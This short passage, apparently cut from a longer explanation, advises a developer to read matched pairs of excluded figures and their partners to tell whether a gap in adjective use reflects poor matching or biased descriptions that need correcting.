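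The developer should then read the 30 pairs in which only the excluded figure got an adjective, and the nine in which only the partner did. If 25 of the 30 excluded figures write mainly about politics and most of their partners don't, the matching was poor and the gap may mean very little. If the partners are just as political, the developer has a list of descriptions to correct.
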